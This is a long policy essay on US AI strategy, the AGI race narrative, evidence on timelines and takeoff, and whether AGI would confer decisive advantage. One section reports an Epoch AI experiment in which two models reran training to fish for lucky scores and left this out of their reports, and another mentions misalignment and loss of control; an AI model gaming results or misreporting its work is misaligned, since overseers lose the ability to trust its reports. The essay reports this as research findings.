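The Department of Energy's recent language makes the Genesis Mission sound more like an AGI project than it is. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 awards worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The projects include a computer simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, and research on enzymes, geothermal energy and particle accelerators. The wording comes from Trump's September 2026 order telling agencies to write "superintelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand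 causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The Genesis Mission is therefore a programme for using AI in science, not a project to build AGI. The order does call for faster AI development, and better chips or scientific models might help companies reach AGI sooner, but the companies still build the frontier models and decide what to train next. In its work on data and practical applications, the mission is closer to Chessen and Martell's proposal than to the commission's. It also barely addresses Aschenbrenner's main security worry, because the order requires vetting and cybersecurity for people who use the government's platform but sets no security rules for the laboratories where companies train and store their best models.

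## Whether Washington took its assumptions from Silicon Valley

Jacob Helberg told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report contained no evidence for this. Some critics think this was typical, and that officials had for years been adopting the AI industry's beliefs that AGI is near, that takeoff will be fast and that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. They charge that a small community supplied these beliefs and profits from them, and that officials acted on them without testing them.

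Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology policy, focuses mainly on who advised the government. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces American chip policy to a few researchers and institutes. Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter, describes a "mind-meld" between Silicon Valley and national security officials. He thinks the two groups came to agree that competition with China mattered above all else, that AGI was imminent, that whoever built it first would probably win, and that America's great advantage was its control over chips.

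Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation, closely examines the funding. Transformer, which covers AI, discloses its own ties to the story. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutes in the story. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist.

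Farrell doubts that AGI is close, but Triolo wrote in 2025 that the United States and China each had enough computing power for very rapid progress towards it through 2027. His main objection is that American officials, believing AGI was close, tried to hold China back.

### How the beliefs reached Washington

According to Transformer, American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Altman was therefore using the comparison seven years before the commission adopted it, though nobody has shown that the commission got it from him.

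In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Eric Schmidt chaired. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). The commission's final report, in March 2021, said the United States must win the AI competition with China, and called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. But the report described no single finish line, and NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said that AI was "not a single technology breakthrough" and that the contest was unlike the race to the Moon.

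Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI, gives the best first-hand account of what happened next. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalls a small group, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins, who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. He says he could not prove this at the time. His strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. This is the clearest documented case of research from an AI laboratory reaching the White House. But the paper described how models improve with more resources and gave no date for AGI.

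In September 2022, Jake Sullivan said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in the most important chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), does not mention AGI, and it lists biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing as technologies that matter most. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the administration barred companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. Both the speech and the ban came before ChatGPT's release that November.

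Buchanan says the export controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI, and that the government justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Alan Estevez, who ran the export control agency, defended them in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* on the grounds that AI would drive future military operations. But Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, interviewed several people from the administration for WIRED and found that some officials had also thought a self-improving system or AGI might be "just over the technical horizon". Both accounts can be true, because an official who expected AGI soon could still use the military argument to persuade colleagues who did not.

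Farrell goes further than the interviews do, in what he calls a surmise. He suspects that the hope of a self-improving AI was the most important reason for the controls, because a country that had one would hardly miss the leverage over China it had given up. Sullivan's later remarks are some evidence against this, at least in his own case. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had a hard time grasping ideas such as recursive self-improvement, and that the original aim was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use against the United States. He also said that language models later changed how officials thought about which technologies to restrict.

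Transformer likewise dates the rise of AGI in official thinking to after ChatGPT's release. Even then, Washington did not settle on a winner-takes-all view. In January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Sullivan's parting warning about AI and predicted no single winner, because other countries would soon match any big advance through their own research, hacking or spying. Sullivan himself wanted Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

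### The split under Trump

Sullivan expected Trump's second administration to keep the chip controls, since he thought Trump's first had started the technology restrictions and Biden's had built them into a strategy. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he says he was somewhat surprised when it didn't keep them. In April 2025, the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It dropped the ban after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president in person, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

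In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, explained why he did not expect one model to dominate. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that a rapid takeoff should have let the leading model improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that "this could change".

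This was good evidence that a takeoff had not begun, but much weaker evidence that one would not happen. Aschenbrenner expected the leader to pull away only after AI could do an AI researcher's job, so close competition before that point is compatible with his theory.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong", although a forecast for 2028 could not yet be proven wrong in 2025. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* replies that arguments like Krishnan's rule out AGI only over a very short period, yet people use them to justify policies that assume AGI is decades away.

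Sacks and Krishnan still wanted to win the race with China, but they changed what winning meant. Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. In January 2026 he was still warning that America could lose the race because of pessimism about AI, as Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported.

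Other people in the administration took AGI more seriously. Vice President JD Vance had referred to the *AI 2027* scenario. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes Krishnan's anger when one of the scenario's creators moved its date later. By May 2026 Sacks had left his job, and the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models before release. The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) attributes the change partly to his departure and partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which frightened security officials because adversaries might use such models to attack American targets. Officials were reacting to what a model could already do, so they didn't need a view on when AGI would arrive.

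### A small community with divided views

The claim that the ideas came from a small community is largely right about the chip controls. Triolo says the controls drew on "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by controlling the hardware it needs, and on the study of choke points, the places in a supply chain where one country can cut off another. CSET brought the two together, and several of its former staff worked on the controls in the White House and the Commerce Department. Buchanan confirms that the group was small and says Sullivan gave it "a lot of rope". Buchanan belonged to the group and may overrate its importance, but Triolo, who thinks the policy was a mistake, describes much the same influence.

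But "Silicon Valley" is a poor name for this community. Triolo traces some of its ideas to Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and CSET is part of Georgetown University. The scaling laws came from an AI company, but interest in supply chains came mostly from people who studied China and national security.

The community was also divided about racing, and some members changed their minds. Triolo quotes Amodei's warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Miles Brundage, who co-wrote an influential 2018 report that drew attention to computing power, now opposes unrestrained competition. The same circles supplied Washington with some of the main arguments against racing, so rejecting the case for a race because of the community's size and closeness would also mean rejecting much of the case against it.

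### Who gains from which belief

Transformer presents plenty of evidence that companies profit from talk of a race. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI, which sells data and software to the armed forces, got a $249 million deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it as a reason to relax copyright rules. Helberg, the commissioner who defended the Manhattan Project proposal, advises Palantir's chief executive.

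Most of this evidence concerns rivalry with China, which is not one of the three beliefs in the critics' charge. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg was already telling senators that regulation might make America fall behind Chinese competitors, using facial recognition as his example. Palantir can sell software to the army whether or not AGI arrives. These companies could make nearly the same argument even if no official in Washington believed in AGI.

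Aschenbrenner has a more direct financial interest in AGI being near. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion. The essay may have helped him raise the money. But someone who expected AGI by 2027 would probably make the same investments, so the fund is weak evidence of whether he believes his forecast. AI laboratories also gain from such forecasts. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as part of a sales pitch to investors, as Lindsay does.

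Chip companies have the opposite interest. If AGI is near and decisive, selling an advanced chip to China could help a rival win. If AGI is distant, the sale mostly brings in revenue and keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology. Nvidia therefore gains when officials believe that AGI is a long way off. Huang's argument for ending the H20 ban, that China should depend on American chips, was close to Sacks's. Triolo puts the cost of the controls to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies stand to gain a lot if the controls are lifted.

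Transformer also reports that Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid for a campaign against a California AI safety bill. Companies like these benefit from light regulation, which is easier to defend if AGI is not imminent. Neither these ties nor Aschenbrenner's fund proves that any of the three men is insincere.

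Donors worried about AI risk have funded institutions on several sides of this dispute. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic could see this as one network promoting both AGI and the companies that hope to build it, but the same foundation also funds Transformer, which published a long attack on the race narrative, and has funded RAND, which has published several critics of racing, including Mueller. A grant to an institute does not mean that the donor paid for a particular paper or chose its conclusion. These donors may also favour criticism of a race because they think haste makes AI more dangerous, so Transformer's argument deserves as much scrutiny as OpenAI's.

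### What officials tested

Triolo accuses officials of making "no effort" to consult a broader group who understood technology, supply chains and China. This goes too far as a claim about Washington in general. The NSCAI's *Final Report* says its members and staff held hundreds of discussions with ethicists, soldiers, academics and entrepreneurs, and Sullivan says he met people who were sceptical of AI. In 2022 he also ran an interagency planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might go. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI.

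An exercise like that can test how the government would respond to an arms race. It is less useful for finding out whether China is in one, because it starts from the assumption that there is a race.

Buchanan's account suggests that the chip controls got a similar review. He describes a "gauntlet" of agencies that had to approve them, which he thinks was reasonable given Nvidia's value and the size of the country they were cutting off. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that their job was practice. Yet he says he never heard the best objection to the policy, that the government lacked the capacity to enforce it. He doesn't accept that objection, but he admits that the responsible agency is chronically short of money. He would also have used a different technical measure to decide which chips to ban in 2022. People who knew the chip business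 well might have caught such problems, which supports Triolo's complaint. Buchanan himself concludes that the government should have acted faster and more aggressively.

Some evidence also suggests that officials never relied on the AGI premises as heavily as the charge implies. In an interview excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Buchanan why people who expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years had proposed so little besides chip controls. Buchanan replied that one could see it coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He called the controls "robustly good", meaning they would help under many assumptions. Choosing such measures was a form of the hedging Sullivan later recommended, and it required less confidence about AGI than a national project would have.

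The charge of not testing the premises fits the 2024 commission much better, since it gave almost no argument for its AGI programme. By then, some policy papers were using shorthand for the belief in decisive advantage. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* summarises it as a "hundred-year dynasty" for the first country to reach AGI, whether or not AGI is the right term. As *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

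Outside government, though, people have examined the premises at length, so they are better described as contested than unexamined. Aschenbrenner set out his assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automated research one by one, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario in enough detail for critics to find faults in it. Fearon, Horowitz and Kahn, and many others have answered them.

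Some of the ideas changed as they reached Washington, and the new versions have had less scrutiny. Triolo points out that Bostrom discussed decisive advantage in relation to how openly people should develop AI, not to rivalry between great powers. Bostrom also thought that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Someone could therefore accept his general argument about decisive advantage and still doubt that chip controls would determine who gains it.

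### What the charge can establish

An official can use where a belief came from, and who profits from it, to judge how much to trust the people who hold it. Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20 per cent, and then the head of an AI laboratory predicts it. If the executive is twice as likely to make that prediction when it is true as when it is false, the official should raise the estimate to about 33 per cent (0.2 × 2 ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8)). If the executive would make the same prediction either way to attract investors, the official has learned nothing and should keep the estimate at 20 per cent, not lower it to zero. The same reasoning applies to a chip seller who says that AGI is far away.

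People who speak against their own interests deserve more attention. Altman had little to gain from calling AGI "not a useful concept", and Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow his own company as well as its rivals. But even these remarks are a poor substitute for measurements of what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. The critics have given officials a good reason to check those measurements before spending money on a race, though they have not shown what officials will find.

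## How soon and how suddenly AGI might arrive

The case for racing includes the claims that AGI is near and that takeoff will be fast. Measurements of AI progress bear on both, but either could be true without the other. AI might match human experts in 2028 and then improve slowly, because each new generation needs another enormous data centre. Or it might not match them until 2045 and then become superintelligent within months. People who doubted in 2024 and 2025 that AI would keep improving quickly have mostly been wrong so far. The evidence on takeoff is newer and much harder to interpret.

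### What Kannegieter doubted in 2024

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 drew a detailed reply within two months. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a Lawfare essay, argued that the forecast depended on four "leaps of faith".

Kannegieter began with the comparison between GPT-4 and a smart high-school student. Models at the time could usually write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few students can do, but they tended to invent court cases when writing a legal brief, a mistake almost any student can avoid. He thought that measuring students and models on one scale hid the weaknesses that would stop a model from doing a whole job.

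Kannegieter's main objection was that language models could not reason. A model that had learned "A is B" often failed to work out that B is A. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language, the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. He concluded that models matched patterns in their training data and would struggle with anything new. AI research, which Aschenbrenner expected them to take over, consists largely of new problems.

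Kannegieter also expected a shortage of data. Analysts thought high-quality public text might run out around 2028, and copyright lawsuits could remove some of it sooner. Experts also leave much of what they know unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading.

The last problem was hallucination, in which a model makes things up. A research agent that builds on its own fabrications will soon produce nothing useful. Even an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would finish a 100-step project without an error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

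Aschenbrenner proposed solving many such problems by "unhobbling" models, for example by giving them tools or letting them work through a question in steps. Kannegieter replied that this helps only if a model can already choose the right tool and the next step. He thought the four problems would take new methods and more time to solve, but he did not call any of them unsolvable. He noted that even with a ten-year delay, AGI would arrive sooner than most AI researchers forecast. In surveys, they gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by about 2060.

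### Which doubts events have overtaken

Kannegieter was wrong about reasoning, at least in any sense that matters for policy. In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the work began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such a plain request can hide the human expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking the answer. But no training data contained the proof, so even if the model was only matching patterns, that was enough to produce original mathematics.

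Ordinary benchmarks changed just as quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Anthropic's best model scored below 10 per cent in early 2026. A successor reached 88 per cent within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Horowitz and Kahn's remark about "shallow reasoning" is therefore out of date too. In mathematics, Schmidt and Xu's doubt that science had a path beyond human intelligence is also out of date.

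The doubt about long projects has also weakened a great deal. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR then found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Models could not finish such tasks if their errors accumulated in the way Kannegieter feared, so they must now make fewer mistakes or catch more of them. Still, a 50 per cent success rate is far too low for a power station or a missile warning system.

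Limits on data have not stopped progress either, although 2028 is still ahead. Companies now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem and gets a reward if its answer is right. This method depends less on new text than on a way to check answers. It works very well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers.

It works less well on tasks where success is hard to define, and on such tasks Kannegieter's point about unrecorded expertise has held up. METR added tasks that call for judgment to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon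 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

His complaint about the high-school comparison was fair too. In late 2025 models excelled at difficult mathematics exams but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report, describe this as a "jagged frontier". They also explain why so many people misjudged GPT-5, which Horowitz and Kahn took as a sign of slow progress. It improved on GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, but OpenAI had released so many models in between that the jump was hard to see.

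Kannegieter was probably most accurate in saying that scale alone would not be enough. Much of the progress since then has come from new methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning and of models that reason at length before answering. These methods had begun to arrive about four months before Kannegieter published.

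Lindsay's claim that the chance of AGI in 2027 is approximately zero could still turn out to be right, especially on his strict definition. Negele and colleagues thought the 2030s the most plausible decade for AGI but allowed for an earlier date. It is still reasonable to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027, but that doubt now needs better support than the claim that models cannot reason.

### The mechanism in "AI 2027"

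In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It describes how the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner expects could produce a takeoff. OpenBrain begins by putting its best model to work on AI research. By March 2027, as *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes, the company has an AI that programs better than any person and 30 times as fast. An AI that can replace the researchers follows within months, and superintelligence soon after.

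This scenario requires an automated researcher as well as an automated programmer. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five of them spent on code. An automated programmer that works 30 times as fast cuts those five hours to ten minutes, but the project still takes five hours and ten minutes, so research goes slightly less than twice as fast. To go much faster, AI must also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

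The title of *AI 2027* made its authors sound more certain than they were. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 and 2031 respectively when the scenario was published. By January 2026 those dates had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers reported a larger change because they compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with the later date by which they gave AGI an even chance. The two can differ, since a forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other single year, at say 15 per cent, and still expect AGI to come after 2030.

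By mid-2026 the authors had moved their forecasts slightly earlier. They estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, AI would take over programming around the middle of 2027, meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. They also became a little more doubtful about a very fast takeoff, because a better algorithm improves a model only after the company retrains it, which takes time.

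The scenario has been fairly accurate about how quickly AI would learn to program. Its most important prediction for the race, that this skill would lead to superintelligence within months, has not yet been tested.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also said that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

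Those figures measure the amount of code, not its value. A contributor to Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 per cent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code that hardly matters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that if people can build ten times as many prototypes but don't have good ideas any more often, most of the extra code will test ideas of little value.

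Anthropic's estimate of who leads its research is more relevant to a takeoff. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster research progressed. If 26 per cent of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if people keep the hardest parts for themselves.

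Asking employees how much faster they work is less reliable. In a May 2026 review, METR concluded that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress would speed up if staff worked faster. Anthropic had estimated that overall progress would double only if its staff's gains were about ten times larger than it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough to double it.

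METR has since tried to measure the pace of progress, using unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding was behind the news in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as before. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further.

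This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has started. METR's comparison period begins at about the time of the earlier speed-up that Epoch AI found, so that speed-up cannot explain Anthropic's recent gains. But outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Judging only by the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

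Anthropic is also only one company. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that, according to Google, Gemini 4 Argon had not reached Google's thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a fairly vague request. Neither this nor anything at Anthropic amounts to full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stressed in June that nobody had achieved this, but added that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

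### What happens when AI works alone

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a useful training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked for a technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method, and neither could use the internet.

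Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 35 per cent if the comparison ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report barely mentioned the repeated runs, and Sol's didn't mention them.

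The models picked lucky results and overstated them. This is close to the problem Kannegieter called hallucination, although the numbers were not invented. In both cases a person has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Newer models did better, but they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, had probably read the paper during training and rebuilt part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough, so Owen and Bye think that coming up with research ideas and carrying them out both remain obstacles. They say AI is "far from automating AI R&D" but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

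The test could understate or overstate AI's ability to do AI research. It used only one human invention, which had worked well enough to merit a paper, and most human researchers given the same time and chips would probably have failed to match it too. The companies can also give their models far more computing power, and they have stronger unreleased models. On the other hand, Epoch AI supplied the goal and a clear way to score the results, while in much of AI research a person first has to decide what is worth measuring.

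A second group of researchers left more of the work to the models. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from these cases that tests with easily checked answers can mislead people about how close AI is to automating research. The result shows that agents can fail at such work, but two papers are too small a sample to say much about how often.

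These failures are consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. AI can make a research team twice as fast while people still choose the questions and notice when a result is too good to be true. But if the team still needs people for this work, they limit how much faster it can go, as the example of the ten-hour project shows. A takeoff measured in months probably requires AI to do this work too.

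### Whether the acceleration will compound

Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

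Whether AI's help with research makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation lets researchers work twice as fast. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the next generations take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and any number of them fit within two years. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, every generation still takes 12 months, even though researchers keep working faster. Today's doubling is compatible with either outcome, because it shows that AI is helping but provides little evidence of how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

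A shortage of computing power could also slow the process. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the strongest, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. The importance of algorithms supports the case for a fast takeoff, since a company can change an algorithm much sooner than it can build a data centre. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a million automated researchers with too few chips would spend much of their time waiting.

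Kaplan's essay is mainly about finding a measure that companies could use to limit their own pace. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested pretraining loss, which scaling laws predict and which is measured after the first stage of training. It can forecast how capable a model will be at that point, but it does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within a limit on loss and still produce a much more capable model. An official watching for takeoff would have the same problem and would probably learn more from how long each new generation takes and how much of the work people still direct.

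### Fast progress and slow effects

Even a fast takeoff inside the laboratories might take a long time to change much outside them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually. Later that year they joined Kokotajlo and others in a statement for Asterisk, which made predictions that could test both camps' views. They expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI came first.

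AI models are beating the benchmarks ahead of that schedule, but routine work has been harder to automate. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. The best two models averaged 65 per cent. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers. So the gap between test and job performance is closing quickly in this kind of office work.

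Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect AI's abilities to keep rising quickly, and they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. They still think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI affects society. In medicine, for example, an AI might design a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to find out whether the drug is safe. The three do not think this delay is fixed, and want to know whether regulators could change the process or let computer simulations replace some of the testing.

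This position does not depend on a late date for AGI. Someone who has been wrong about nearly all AI progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 could still be right that hospitals will take years to use the results. The speed of takeoff is also a separate question from the date. If AGI arrives in 2028 but each improvement is harder than the last, Aschenbrenner will have been nearly right about the date but wrong about an intelligence explosion, and a rival six months behind will still be about six months behind.

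Supporters of racing can again reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove such bottlenecks itself. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right to doubt this for medicine, because even a very capable AI would have to wait for a drug's slow side effects to appear. Their argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't need anyone's approval.

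## Whether AGI would give one state a decisive advantage

A takeoff inside an American laboratory would let the United States dominate other countries only if its lead lasted long enough for it to use. The new system would also have to be good at something that produces military or economic power, and the government or companies would have to put it to that use on a large scale. Rivals would have to be unable to counter it.

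Suppose an American model designs an excellent drone for hunting submarines. If shipyards need five years to build enough of them, the American lead has to last that long. A Chinese laboratory that had an equally good model three months later could have its own drones soon after the United States did. Even if China never caught up, it could put more of its missiles on trucks, and the United States would gain very little from the drones.

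If the four steps were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 per cent (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). They probably aren't independent, because a very fast takeoff would make a given lead more valuable, produce more applications and leave rivals less time to respond. Someone who expects such a takeoff should therefore put the figure well above 6 per cent.

### Stokes on turning capability into power

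In an August 2026 report on superpowers and AGI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, is deputy director of the CNAS Indo-Pacific Security Program, and his report is mostly about this conversion. AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply or better than the alternatives. An army that lacks fuel trucks, for example, gains little from a system that plans its fuel supply perfectly.

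Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Each could fall short.

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** AGI could make a country richer and its factories more productive. But a country with a million automated engineers would still need copper, power lines and building permits.
- **Influence over the world's information.** If most people got their news from one country's AI, that country could shape what they believed about a war. Other governments could block the service or build their own, and China already keeps out many American ones.
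- **New military capabilities.** AGI might design better weapons and plan better campaigns, but the armed forces would have to buy the weapons, train with them and trust the plans.
- **Misalignment or loss of control on a large scale.** This could weaken the leading state first, since it would have the most powerful systems.
- **Downstream political effects.** AGI might make a government popular by making people richer, or bring it down by putting them out of work. Stokes wants programmes to cushion the effects on society.

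The fourth mechanism hardly seems like an advantage, and the fifth could either help or hurt the state that gets AGI first. That state could therefore end up weaker, a possibility the commission ignored in its recommendation.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House, argues that AGI might make smarter decisions than people and might also make faster ones. It predicts that political and military realities would make both abilities less revolutionary than they sound. *The Path of Most Resistance*, also from Perry World House, argues that AGI could cause a strategic surprise, but only if armed forces have integrated it into their capabilities.

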